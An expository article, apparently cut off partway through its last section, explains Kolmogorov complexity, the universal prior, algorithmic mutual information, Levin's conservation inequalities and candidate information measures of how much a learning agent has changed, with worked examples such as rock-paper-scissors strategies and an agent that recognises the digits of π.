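# Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of learning, and its relation to AIXI

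## Background: shortest programs, probabilities and agents

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the object and then stops. It is the central quantity of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of its shortest description. Any text, picture or table of measurements can be encoded in zeros and ones, so a definition for binary strings covers them all. A string with a strong pattern has a program far shorter than itself, while a string without one has no program much shorter than a literal copy.

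Finding a pattern in a set of observations makes it possible to describe them more briefly, so theorists have used program length to measure what an agent gains, or how much it changes, when it learns. Program length is also used in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed around 2000. AIXI weights each hypothesis about its surroundings by the length of the program that expresses it.

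Ray Solomonoff (1960 and 1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) independently arrived at the idea of program length. According to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Kolmogorov and Chaitin wanted to quantify the information in a sequence and use it to define randomness, whereas Ray Solomonoff wanted to predict how the sequence would continue.

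### Machines and programs

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes, and its memory is unlimited. Most Turing machines carry out one fixed procedure, but a universal Turing machine can carry out the procedure of any other, because its input can consist of a description of the other machine followed by that machine's input. Ordinary programming languages such as LISP or Java are universal in the same sense, provided the computer has enough memory. To compare program lengths, one has to fix a single universal machine in advance, called the reference machine.

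The programs also have to be self-delimiting, which means that a program's own bits determine where it ends. Otherwise, a message can be ambiguous. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of the code words 0, 00 and 000, with which the message 0000 could be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. The ambiguity disappears if no code word is the beginning of another. A machine with such a set of programs reads its input from left to right, one bit at a time and without backing up, and the program ends where the machine halts.

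Any string can be put into this form by adding a modest number of bits. The crude method is to write n ones, then a zero, then the n bits of the string, which takes 2n + 1 bits. A much shorter encoding uses this method only for the string's length, written in binary, and then appends the string itself. That takes about n + 2 log n + 1 bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). For a string of a million bits, the overhead is about 40 bits.

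K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine output x and halt. Kolmogorov's first paper on the subject, like much of the early literature, allowed programs that are not self-delimiting. The resulting "plain" complexity, often written C(x), differs from K(x) by at most a term of the order of the logarithm of x's length. From here on, K stands for both.

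Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine receives y as an additional input. Suppose y is a long novel and x is the same novel with the letters in reverse order. K(x) is large, but K(x|y) is only the length of an instruction to reverse the input. If y is instead an unrelated record of coin flips, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x). K(x|y) cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant, since a program can ignore y. Even receiving only the length of x can shorten the program. In the earlier example, the 40 bits of overhead vanish, up to a constant, if the machine receives the number one million as input.

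The definition extends from strings to probability distributions. For a distribution P, K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P(x) for any x to any requested precision.

### The invariance theorem

K depends on the reference machine, and a different machine gives different values. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines, with complexities K₁ and K₂, there is a constant c such that for every string x

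|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program for the first machine that runs programs for the second. The interpreter followed by the second machine's shortest program for x is a program for x on the first machine, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives the bound in the other direction. The constant is the length of the longer interpreter. It does not depend on x, so it becomes negligible for long enough strings.

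Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 paper, guessed that reasonable choices of machine would give values that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If so, the text of *War and Peace* is long enough that its complexity is, for practical purposes, a definite number. He also thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100. Grünwald and Vitányi are stricter. They treat the theory as asymptotic and consider it nearly uninformative to state that one particular string has complexity exactly b. The choice of machine matters a good deal more when an agent's behaviour depends on it.

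### Most strings have no short program

A simple count shows that compressible strings are rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Any program that saves more than c bits on one of them has fewer than n − c bits itself, and there are fewer than 2^(n−c) binary strings that short:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 10 this is fewer than one in a thousand, and for c = 20 fewer than one in a million. The argument doesn't depend on Turing machines and holds for every lossless compression method.

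A short program can print a string of a million alternating bits (010101...) by repeating the pair 01 until it reaches the right length. The instructions have a fixed size, and only the number giving the length varies. One million takes 20 bits in binary, and making the number self-delimiting adds about nine more, by a bound in *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007). The complexity of the string is therefore some tens of bits plus a constant for the instructions. Some lengths can be described in fewer bits. To print 2^20 (1,048,576) alternating bits, the program can store the number 20 and a rule for taking powers of two instead of the full length.

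Take a million flips of a fair coin. By the count above, the probability that the result has a program shorter than 999,980 bits is less than one in a million. A program that contains the string literally needs about 1,000,040 bits plus a constant. The string's complexity is therefore almost certainly very close to a million bits, and no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. Strings without patterns have high K, so pure noise has a higher K than any novel of the same length.

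Some strings fall between these extremes because their only regularity is statistical. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a million flips have a complexity of about 469,000 bits, because the imbalance allows some compression but the order of the flips is still random. Other strings look random but have very short programs. For the first n binary digits of π, for example, K grows only as log n. A statistical test might well miss such patterns, and no general procedure can reliably find them, because K is uncomputable.

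### What an event of given probability costs

The figure of 469,000 bits comes from the relation between probability and code length. *Algorithmic information theory* (Shen, 2014) starts with the example of labelling the 26 letters of the alphabet. Five bits are enough because there are 32 five-bit strings, while four bits give only 16. In general, labelling N equally likely possibilities, each with probability 1/N, takes log N bits. An event of probability p therefore takes log(1/p) bits. One side of a fair coin takes 1 bit, an event with one chance in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and a certain event takes none.

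The same formula holds for unequal probabilities, though the reason is less obvious. An endless string of bits generated by fair coin flips has a 2^(−L) chance of beginning with a particular code word of length L. In a self-delimiting code no word begins another, so at most one code word can stand at the start of the string, and the chances for all the code words add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. Each code word of length L therefore takes a share of 2^(−L) from a total of 1, and shorter words take larger shares. The best choice is to give an event of probability p a share equal to p, which means a code word of length log(1/p), rounded up to a whole number.

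For four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths of exactly log(1/p). Their average length is 1.75 bits, against 2 bits for a code whose words are all the same length. Claude Shannon, who founded the older, probabilistic theory of information in 1948, proved that no self-delimiting code has a lower average length than the Shannon entropy of the source, which is the sum of p log(1/p) over all outcomes. He also proved that rounding each log(1/p) up to a whole number adds at most one bit to the average. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.469 bits per flip.

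Entropy and K are both measured in bits, but entropy is an average over everything a source might emit, while K is a property of a single object, whatever its origin. A source that always sends one of the same two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if both messages are long, patternless strings with very high K. Conversely, a fair coin might produce a million zeros. A code designed for the coin uses a million bits to encode them, as it would for any other sequence of a million tosses, although the string can be described in a few dozen bits.

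Kolmogorov argued for a measure of single objects using examples where a probabilistic source is hard to imagine. He doubted that it made sense to treat *War and Peace* as one member of a set of possible novels, each with a probability. His definition needs no such set, and it can include what a reader already knows as the y in K(x|y). He reported experiments at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts continued. Their success gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character for the conditional complexity of the text, given the guesser's knowledge of language, style and content.

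Where there is a source with a computable distribution P, the two quantities agree on average. A program for P, together with a code word of about log(1/P(x)) bits, is enough to reconstruct x, so

K(x) ≤ log(1/P(x)) + K(P) + a constant.

Averaging over x gives an expected complexity of at most the entropy plus K(P) and the constant. It cannot be less than the entropy, because the shortest programs form a self-delimiting code and Shannon's lower limit applies to them. For a million flips of the biased coin, K(P) is dozens of bits, while the entropy is 469,000 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi find it remarkable that the shortest programs are nearly optimal for every computable source, even though each source has a different optimal code.

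### The universal prior

Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities. A string x whose shortest program has K(x) bits might be given a probability of 2^(−K(x)), making simple strings more likely than complex ones before any evidence is seen. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, similarly assigned probabilities to sequences based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. The modern version includes all programs that produce a string, not just the shortest.

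Feed the reference machine with the flips of a fair coin, and let it write its output from left to right without ever erasing. It does not have to halt. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as a sum,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

over all programs p that lead the machine to write x, whatever it writes afterwards. A program enters the sum only if no shorter beginning of it has already led to x, so that nothing counts twice.

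M is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than one. After writing x, some programs write another 0 or 1, but others halt or run forever without writing another symbol. The probability of those other programs is lost at each step, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x).

The defect is worth accepting because it allows a universal prior. Zvonkin and Levin's *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts* proves that there is a universal semimeasure among those that a program can approximate ever more closely from below. This semimeasure gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other such semimeasure Q gives it, and the fraction depends on Q but not on the string. No universal distribution exists among the computable probability distributions, so a prior that neglects none of them must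 lie outside their class.

M is such a universal semimeasure, and up to a constant factor it has a second form, as a weighted average. Take every semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below (this includes every computable probability distribution), give it the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and add up the weighted probabilities ν(x). M(x) is then at least as large as any single term of the sum. In bits,

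log(1/M(x)) ≤ log(1/ν(x)) + K(ν) + a constant.

Someone who encodes data with M without knowing its source therefore uses at most about K(ν) bits more than someone who knows the source is ν, no matter how much data there is.

The shortest program for x is one of the programs in the sum for M(x), so log(1/M(x)) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant. In the other direction, the gap is at most of the order of the logarithm of the length of x. It can arise because K has to cover the information about where to stop. For example, a program that prints 0101… forever contributes the same amount to M for the first hundred symbols as for the first million, so log(1/M) stays below a fixed bound. K also has to include the length, which takes about 20 bits for a million symbols, as in the earlier example. Zvonkin and Levin compare their universal semimeasure with a variant of complexity in which the program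 receives a position and only has to output the symbol there, so it need not contain the length. For this variant, the discrepancy is at most about twice the logarithm of the complexity itself.

An imaginary scene by Grace Solomonoff seems to contradict the near agreement between K and log(1/M), but it only shows an unfinished search. Kolmogorov finds a single program of 100 bits for his string, and Ray Solomonoff finds 2^50 programs of 110 bits each for his. Kolmogorov's program has a weight of 2^(−100) and Solomonoff's programs have a combined weight of 2^(−60), so Solomonoff's string is far more probable although the best program found for it is longer. Because K and log(1/M) nearly agree, a string of total weight 2^(−60) must, within the error term, have a program of about 60 bits, which Solomonoff has not yet found. The number of programs matters for a searcher with limited time, but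 in the ideal theory the length of the shortest program alone gives log(1/M) to within the error term.

### Agents and environments

So far, the data have not depended on what the learner does. Hutter calls problems passive when the decision-maker's actions do not affect what comes next, and active when they do. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is a passive problem because the choice does not change the weather. Chess and medical treatment are active problems, since a move changes the rest of the game and a wrong treatment may kill the patient.

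In the standard model of the active case, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment then returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number between fixed bounds. The history is the complete record of actions and percepts so far, and the agent may use all of it to choose its next action. The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards. Rewards can be scarce. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, so during the game it gets no direct indication of which moves were good.

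In this model, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept after any history and action. The rule may depend on the whole history, and the agent may be unable to return to an earlier situation or undo a mistake. In the simplest case, the environment is a deterministic program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Hutter treats a noisy environment as a mixture of such programs. Either way, the rule has a shortest program, so K applies to an environment as it does to a string. The universal prior also carries over, except that it now gives the probability of a sequence of percepts given the agent's actions, and assigns no probability to the actions themselves.

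## Information gained about something else

An agent that records a million coin flips has a memory of very high complexity, but it has learned nothing about the weather or how its opponent plays chess. The memory's complexity measures only how much the agent stores, so measuring how much it knows about some target requires comparing the target's complexity with and without access to the memory.

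### Algorithmic mutual information

The algorithmic mutual information between x and y is the number of bits by which having x shortens the description of y:

I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x).

Kolmogorov introduced this difference in 1965 as the information in x about y. Since K(y|x) exceeds K(y) by at most a constant, the difference is never below zero by more than that constant. The information in x about itself is K(x), up to a constant, because a machine given x needs only a short instruction to copy it. According to *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019), this is why Kolmogorov described K(x) as the information in x about itself.

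Suppose the weather in a town follows a rule y whose shortest program has 500 bits. If an agent's memory x holds a million coin flips, describing the rule given the memory still takes about 500 bits, so the memory contains no information about the rule. A 2,000-bit memory that includes the program among unrelated notes contains all 500 bits. No memory can contain more, because K(y|x) cannot be negative. A memory also cannot contain much more information about the rule than the memory's own complexity, because a program for the memory followed by one that computes the rule from the memory is a program for the rule. The complexity of a memory therefore limits what the agent can know about a target, but most of the memory may be irrelevant to that target.

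The information in x about y is nearly the same as the information in y about x. To describe both objects, one can describe x first and then y with the help of x, which takes about K(x) + K(y|x) bits. Substituting this into the definition gives

I(x:y) ≈ K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Both objects now enter in the same way. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) puts the error at about the logarithm of the larger of the two complexities.

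The error arises because the shortest program for x, written x\*, contains slightly more information than x does. Running x\* produces x, and counting its bits gives K(x), which no general procedure can compute from x. If K(y|x\*) replaces K(y|x) in the definition, the symmetry holds up to a constant. With K(y|x), a logarithmic error is unavoidable. Peter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) include a theorem by Leonid Levin that K(y) − K(y|x) is not even asymptotically symmetric.

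For strings of a million bits, the logarithm of the length is about 20. An error of that size hardly matters if the strings share 100,000 bits, but it can be larger than the shared information if they share only five. *Symmetry of Information* (2012) considers the case in which x contains only a constant amount of information about y. The general formula still allows y to contain a logarithmic number of bits about x.

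Just as the average of K is close to entropy, the average of I(x:y) is close to Shannon's mutual information, which is the sum of the two sources' entropies minus the entropy of the pair. Grünwald and Vitányi show this for pairs drawn from a computable joint distribution p, with a gap of the order of K(p).

*Information Distance* (2010) distinguishes mutual information from common information, which is a string z that short programs can extract from both x and y. Two objects can have a great deal of mutual information and very little common information, so their mutual information need not be a passage that occurs in both. An agent might therefore know 500 bits about a target without any part of its memory being those 500 bits.

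### What an observation adds

Most agents already know something, and a second copy of the morning paper adds nothing to the first. The conditional form of mutual information allows for this. If z is what the agent already has, the information that x adds about y is

I(x:y|z) = K(y|z) − K(y|x,z).

When this is zero, up to a constant, x is of no further use in compressing y for someone who has z.

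The gains from successive observations add up. If an agent receives x₁ and then x₂, the total is

I(x₁,x₂ : y) = I(x₁:y) + I(x₂:y|x₁),

because the term K(y|x₁) appears once with each sign and cancels. The total is the same in either order, but the share of each observation can change completely. Take a message encrypted by combining each bit with a bit from a random key of the same length. The encrypted text alone has almost no information about the message, and neither does the key, but together they determine it. Whichever of them arrives second therefore accounts for the whole gain. So there's no fixed number of bits that an observation is worth. Its value depends on the target and on what the agent had before.

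*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik et al., 2021) applies the conditional form to the feedback an agent receives from rewards. In its example, customers of a taqueria fall ill from contaminated meat. Their complaints should change the choice of filling but not how the cook heats the tortillas. Chang and his co-authors therefore require that the corrections to different decisions have zero mutual information, given the record of events and the agent's current decision rules. This mutual information cannot be computed, so they look for hidden dependencies in the structure of the learning algorithm. They limit their theoretical claims to strings of increasing length, since equality up to a constant means little for a few short strings.

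### Randomness deficiency

How much an observation can add depends partly on how surprising it is. Take a finite set S and one of its members, x. A program that has S can pick out x by its position in the list, so K(x|S) is at most log|S| plus a constant, where |S| is the number of members. The randomness deficiency of x is the amount by which its complexity falls short of this limit:

δ(x|S) = log|S| − K(x|S).

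A typical member has a deficiency near zero. Fewer than one member in 2^c has a deficiency above c, by the same counting argument as for incompressible strings. The string of a million zeros is an atypical member of the set of all million-bit strings, with a deficiency of nearly a million.

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, Levin (1984) explains the purpose of randomness deficiency with a lottery whose director's son wins the main prize ten years running. Every sequence of ten winners is equally improbable, so if someone notices the pattern only afterwards, classical probability theory gives no rigorous reason for suspicion, but randomness deficiency does. If a million people enter each year, a sequence of ten winners takes about 199 bits to specify. Naming one person and repeating the name takes about 20 bits, plus a constant,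 so the deficiency is around 180 bits. The test is legitimate after the event because it covers all short descriptions at once, and few outcomes have short descriptions.

Levin also uses deficiency to interpret mutual information. If two independent sources produced x and y with probabilities of about 2^(−K(x)) and 2^(−K(y)), the pair would have a probability of about 2^(−K(x)−K(y)). The pair's shortest description has K(x,y) bits, so its deficiency under this assumption is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), which is the mutual information. Mutual information therefore measures how implausible it is that x and y arose independently.

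### Players as sets of games

Epstein and Betke (2011), in *An Information Theoretic Representation of Agent Dynamics as Set Intersections*, use these quantities to measure what two players learn about each other. They write each complete game as a string and represent a player as the set of all games that the player's strategy allows, across all possible moves by the opponent. The intersection A∩B contains the games that players A and B can play against each other.

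Their example is two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Player A always plays rock. Player B opens with paper and then copies the opponent's first move. A's opponent has three possible moves in each round, so A's set contains nine games, and B's set contains nine for the same reason. The only game in both sets is the one in which A plays rock twice and B plays paper, then rock.

If A sees every game that the two can play, the knowledge it receives about B is

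K(A∩B|A).

This is a conditional mutual information. The full expression subtracts K(A∩B|A,B), but that term is only a constant because a machine given both sets can compute which games they share. A's set has 2^|A| subsets, so the knowledge is at most about |A| bits, a maximum that Epstein and Betke call A's capacity. The shortfall from this maximum is the randomness deficiency of A∩B among the subsets of A.

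In their chess example, Bob only moves his knight back and forth. His opponent Anatoly learns almost nothing from their games, because a short program can pick them out of the games in Anatoly's repertoire. Bob has a much smaller capacity than Anatoly but can fill nearly all of it, since Anatoly's replies are complicated relative to Bob's strategy.

For a single game x, the information that A receives about B is

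K(x|A) − K(x|A,B).

The first term is the complexity of the game for someone who knows only A's strategy, and the subtracted term is its complexity for someone who knows both strategies. If the players choose some moves at random, those choices count in both terms and cancel, leaving only the part of the game that B's strategy explains.

If both strategies are deterministic, the two sets have exactly one game in common. Someone who knows both strategies can compute that game, so the subtracted term is a constant. The information therefore equals log|A| minus the game's randomness deficiency within A's set. If that set contains nine games, A can learn at most log 9, or about 3.2 bits.

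Counting B's possible strategies confirms this figure. A deterministic strategy for two rounds consists of one of three opening moves and a reply to each of the opponent's three possible openings, so there are 3 × 27 = 81 strategies. In the game, B opens with paper and answers rock with rock, which leaves nine possible strategies, a ninth of the original number. Specifying B's strategy took about 6.3 bits before the game and takes about 3.2 bits afterwards. More games won't reduce this further, because A always opens with rock and never finds out how B answers paper or scissors.

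The 3.2 bits should not be taken as a value of K. The instruction that selects a game from a list might take dozens of bits on one reference machine and almost none on another, so in a case this small the machine-dependent constant can be much larger than the quantity being measured. Longer games are less sensitive to the choice of machine. Over a thousand rounds, the set of a deterministic player contains 3^1000 games, so the ceiling is about 1,585 bits.

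Two players can learn different amounts from the same game even if their sets are the same size. In another of Epstein and Betke's chess examples, Anatoly draws Boris into a King's Gambit, an opening Anatoly knows well, and Boris makes the most obvious reply at every turn. The game has a high deficiency within Anatoly's set and a low one within Boris's, so Boris learns more.

The strategies are fixed in this model. A's set contains its reply to every move, and playing a game does not change the set. The formulas therefore give the information the games make available about B, whether or not A plays differently afterwards.

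### Rebuilding an opponent and finding simpler winners

Epstein and Betke prove that one game x between A and an opponent B is enough to reconstruct some player B′ that could have played it. Given A's strategy and x, describing B′ takes only a few extra bits, on the order of log K(B|A) plus the logarithm of the game's length. Given A's strategy alone, the complexity of B′ is at most the information that x provides about B, plus terms of the same logarithmic order. The theorem requires the family of permitted players to have a simple description and B′ to belong to that family.

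The theorem only requires B′ to be capable of playing the one game, so B′ may differ from B. In the rock-paper-scissors example, B′ could be a player that plays paper and then rock regardless of its opponent, although B would behave differently against an opponent who opened with scissors. A player that allows every possible game satisfies the theorem trivially, so the result is informative only when the family excludes such players. The theorem proves that a short description exists but does not give a practical way to find it.

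The other theorems are easier to understand when one of the players is an environment. Epstein and Betke represent an agent by the set of histories its policy allows, and an environment by the set of possible histories in which the total reward reaches a chosen threshold. If the sets overlap, the agent can reach the threshold. In a noisy environment this may take a lot of luck, because the environment's set includes every possible history that reaches the threshold, however unlikely.

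An agent that reaches the threshold may carry much information unrelated to the environment. Epstein and Betke prove that this information can be left out. If B can interact with A, so can another player B′ whose complexity is at most about I(A:B). The error consists of the complexity of the family of players and some logarithmic terms, one of which accounts for the time it takes to compute A. In the weather example, an agent that stores a million irrelevant bits would have a counterpart that could reach the same reward without them. The counterpart may do worse in other environments, where some of the discarded bits might have been useful.

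If 2^k players, each with a complexity of at most r bits, can beat a chess player called Magnus, then a simpler player, with a complexity of about r − k bits, can beat him too. This follows from a theorem by Vereshchagin and Vitányi. Roughly, if winners are common among all players of complexity up to r, a much smaller list of players, made without reference to Magnus, will still include a winner. That winner can be identified by its position in the list, which takes about r − k bits.

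For example, if 2^400 players of at most 1,000 bits beat Magnus, there is a winner of about 600 bits, up to the error terms. With only a million winners (about 2^20), the figure drops from 1,000 bits to about 980, and the error terms could easily cancel that reduction. The theorem is useful in practice only when the number of winners is enormous.

### No information from nothing

In all these cases the information about B came from playing against B. An agent might hope to get more by processing what it already has, but computation cannot add much. Suppose a program f turns x into f(x). Any program that produces y from f(x) can be converted into one that produces y from x, by running f first. Hence

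I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + a constant.

The rule includes the term K(f) because the program f might itself contain information about y. At the extreme, f ignores its input and prints y, but then it is at least K(y) bits long. A short program can add only a few bits of information about y, even though working out the consequences of what one knows can feel like learning. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the rule as the algorithmic counterpart of the data-processing inequality in Shannon's theory.

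Levin compares such processing to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. He proves the rule for the symmetric form of mutual information and extends it to random processing. Randomness needs separate treatment because a random string might match the target by luck. The chance that 1,000 coin flips reproduce a target of 1,000 patternless bits is 2^(−1000), but if they do, they provide about 1,000 bits of information about it. Levin's inequality therefore limits the average of 2^I, where I is the information gained, not just the average of I. The lucky case contributes 2^1000 × 2^(−1000) = 1 to this average, so it adds only a constant factor. This limit implies that the probability of gaining more than c bits by chance is at most about 2^(−c).

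Under Kolmogorov's 1965 definition, x could contain more information about part of y than about all of y. Kolmogorov and, separately, Zvonkin and Levin showed that this anomaly was at most logarithmic. A definition Levin published in 1974 reduced it to a constant and extended mutual information to infinite sequences. Nikolay Vereshchagin later supplied proofs for that version in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019).

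Levin proposed the Independence Postulate to apply the result to the physical world. It concerns two sequences. The first can be located in the world by a short reference, such as a library's mathematical publications. The second can be defined by a short mathematical property, such as the list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10^10 symbols. Under the postulate, their mutual information is less than the combined length of the reference and the property. Levin argues that known physical processes reduce to computation and chance, neither of which creates information. He accepts that no one can prove the postulate, since it is a claim about the world rather than mathematics.

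Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version for prediction that uses the universal prior in place of K. Let q be all the background information available, let p be another string, and let x be the data. Write M^q(x) for the universal prior of x when the reference machine can look things up in q, and M^(p,q)(x) when it can look things up in both. The information in p about x, given q, is

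MI^q(p:x) = log( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ).

For each bit of information, access to p doubles the probability of the data. The definition is asymmetric because x is a finite output, while p is something the machine can read and may be infinitely long. Up to a constant, the amount of information lies between zero and log(1/M^q(x)), the number of bits needed to encode the data without p.

The amount of information gained depends heavily on the background. A copy of *Hamlet* provides almost no information about the play to a machine with internet access, since a short command already retrieves the text, but it provides nearly all of it to a machine without access. Storing more also does not necessarily provide more information about the data. If p consists of a short program followed by an endless stream of random bits, its complexity is infinite, but it typically has very little information about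 the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues then fix x and q, and let a program r generate p using q and any number of coin flips, assuming that the output is endless with probability one. On average, p has no more information about x than r has, and no more than the length of r in bits plus a constant. As in Levin's inequality, the bound applies to the average of 2^MI, so it also limits the chance of gaining much more information through lucky guesses. If r has 1,000 bits, the chance that p has more than 1,050 bits of information about x is at most about 2^(−50).

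The proof works because M^q includes every program. A random input to the reference machine has a chance of about 2^(−length of r) of running r and then using the resulting p to produce x. M^q(x) is therefore at least that fraction of the average of M^(p,q)(x), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel containing every possible book of 410 pages. A short program can print the whole library, including a book that matches the unseen data exactly. This is consistent with the theorem because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, directions to that book would be as complex as the text itself, so the library as a whole provides no useful information about the data. They draw a similar conclusion about an engineer who builds a predictor. She can give it everything she knows, including any information about the data, but she cannot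 create more of that information by writing a clever program. This limits how far any predictor she builds can outperform the universal prior.

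## How much a learner has changed

Mutual information needs a target. Where nobody can say in advance what an agent ought to find out, one alternative is to compare the agent with its own past. Write the agent's complete internal state as one string before an episode and as another string afterwards. A candidate measure of what it learned is

K(after|before),

the number of bits it takes to specify the new state to someone who has the old one. If nothing has changed, this is only a constant. The measure requires no opinion about which changes matter.

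### The input sets a ceiling

An agent with a fixed update rule u computes its new state from its old state and the input x. A program can do the same by generating x from the old state and then applying u. Therefore

K(after|before) ≤ K(x|before) + K(u) + a constant.

K(x|before) measures the information in the input that the agent could not have reconstructed from what it already had. For a fixed rule u, K(u) does not depend on the input, so it can be included in the constant. If the state contains the agent's own code, the K(u) term is unnecessary, because the program can read the rule from the old state. If the agent flips coins while it updates, the flips count as part of x.

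The inequality sets only an upper limit on the change, since an agent can receive a million bits and ignore them. Thinking without input changes the state very little by this measure. If an agent computes for a million steps, anyone can reproduce its final state from the old state, the rule and the number of steps, which takes about 30 bits to specify. Any theorems the agent proved during those steps require no additional bits.

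### Three agents

Suppose an agent stores the results of 1,000 coin flips. Specifying its new state from the old one takes about 1,000 bits, so by this measure it has learned a great deal. But the stored results don't help it predict the next flip or anything else.

Another agent starts with 1,000 random bits in memory and erases them. A short instruction to clear the memory turns the old state into the new one, so K(after|before) is close to zero. Going back would take about 1,000 bits, because the empty memory holds no information about what was there.

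The last agent has recorded the first 10,000 binary digits of π without recognizing them. It guesses each further digit and is right half the time. Then it recognizes the digits as π's and replaces them with a short program that computes them. It now predicts every further digit correctly, yet K(after|before) is at most the length of that program plus a constant, perhaps a few hundred bits on a convenient machine.

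A longer rule would hardly raise the figure. Suppose the shortest program for some stored data has 5,000 bits. Given the data and the number 5,000, a fixed procedure can run all programs of that length side by side until one outputs the data. Describing this search takes about 20 bits for the number, in self-delimiting form, plus a constant for the instructions. The search may involve 2^5000 programs, but K doesn't count running time.

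The candidate measure therefore ranks the agents almost backwards. It gives the most credit for storing noise and very little for the discovery.

### Information distance

One fault is easy to repair. The empty string is only a few bits away from every other string, which is why *Information Distance*, published in 1998 by Charles Bennett, Péter Gács, Ming Li, Paul Vitányi and Wojciech Zurek, rejects K(y|x) as a measure of how far apart two objects are. For Bennett and his co-authors, the information distance between two strings x and y is the number of bits in the smallest program able to turn either string into the other. Such a program cannot be shorter than either conditional complexity. They prove that it need not be much longer than the larger one, so the distance is

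max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

up to a logarithmic term.

The same instructions can turn the old memory into the new one and the new one back into the old. Suppose an agent overwrites 1,000 random bits with 1,000 fresh ones, so each direction requires 1,000 bits. A string with a 1 wherever the two memories differ and a 0 wherever they agree turns either memory into the other. That string is 1,000 bits long, so the distance is 1,000 bits, not 2,000.

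The proof extends this to all pairs of strings by drawing a line between every two strings that programs of at most k bits can convert into each other. Each string has fewer than 2^(k+1) partners. The lines are colored so that no two lines meeting at a string have the same color, which lets someone who holds either string find the other from the color of the line between them. A few times 2^k colors are enough, so naming one takes about k bits. The logarithmic term covers the numbers needed to reconstruct the drawing. *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (2020) proves that, for self-delimiting programs, the distance exceeds the maximum by an amount of the order of log log n for some pairs of n-bit strings.

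Adding the two conditional complexities also gives a symmetric measure, which assigns 2,000 bits to the overwriting agent. The sum can be interpreted physically as the least number of irreversible bit operations needed to turn one string into the other, in a computation that is otherwise reversible and does not keep its program. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* points out that both measures put a string x at a distance of K(x) from the empty string. An agent that wipes its entire memory therefore changes by the amount of information the memory contained.

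Information distance is also small for superficial changes. The positive and negative prints of a photograph differ in every pixel, but a short program converts one into the other. If an agent inverted every bit of its memory and read it accordingly, the information distance between its old and new states would be only a constant.

For the three agents, the figures in bits are roughly as follows.

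| Agent | K(after\|before) | K(before\|after) | Information distance | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores 1,000 coin flips | 1,000 | almost 0 | 1,000 | no better |
| Erases 1,000 random bits | almost 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no worse |
| Replaces digits of π with a program | a few hundred at most | a few dozen | a few hundred at most | from half right to always right |

The distance registers the change in the erasing agent, but it still counts noise as change and gives little weight to a conclusion reached by computation. The discovery needs only a short description in either direction, because the program can regenerate the digits once it is given the number to print.

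Looking at behavior gives the expected ranking here. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022) measures how much an animal has learned from the probabilities of its actions before and after training, adding up

p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

over the situations in the task and the possible actions. An animal that at first chooses at random between two ports, and later always chooses the one with the reward, has learned 1 bit. Rats in one experiment had to tap twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Before training their intervals were 400 ± 200 milliseconds and afterwards 700 ± 170, which comes to about 1.7 bits if both distributions are bell-shaped. By the same formula, the agent that recognized π gains 1 bit for each further digit it has to predict, and the agent that stored coin flips gains nothing.

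This works only after someone has chosen the task, and the formula does not measure whether the new behavior is any good. An animal that settled on the empty port would also score 1 bit. A theory based only on descriptions of states or data, without a task, needs another way to separate patterns from noise.

### Splitting a description into regularities and residue

K(x) adds up whatever is regular in x and whatever is random, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) has recently restated. Kolmogorov himself proposed a way to separate them in the 1970s. Describe x in two parts: a finite set S that contains x, and then the position of x in a list of the members of S. The set expresses the regularities, and the position is the residue. Since the two parts together determine x,

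K(x) ≤ K(S) + log|S| + a constant.

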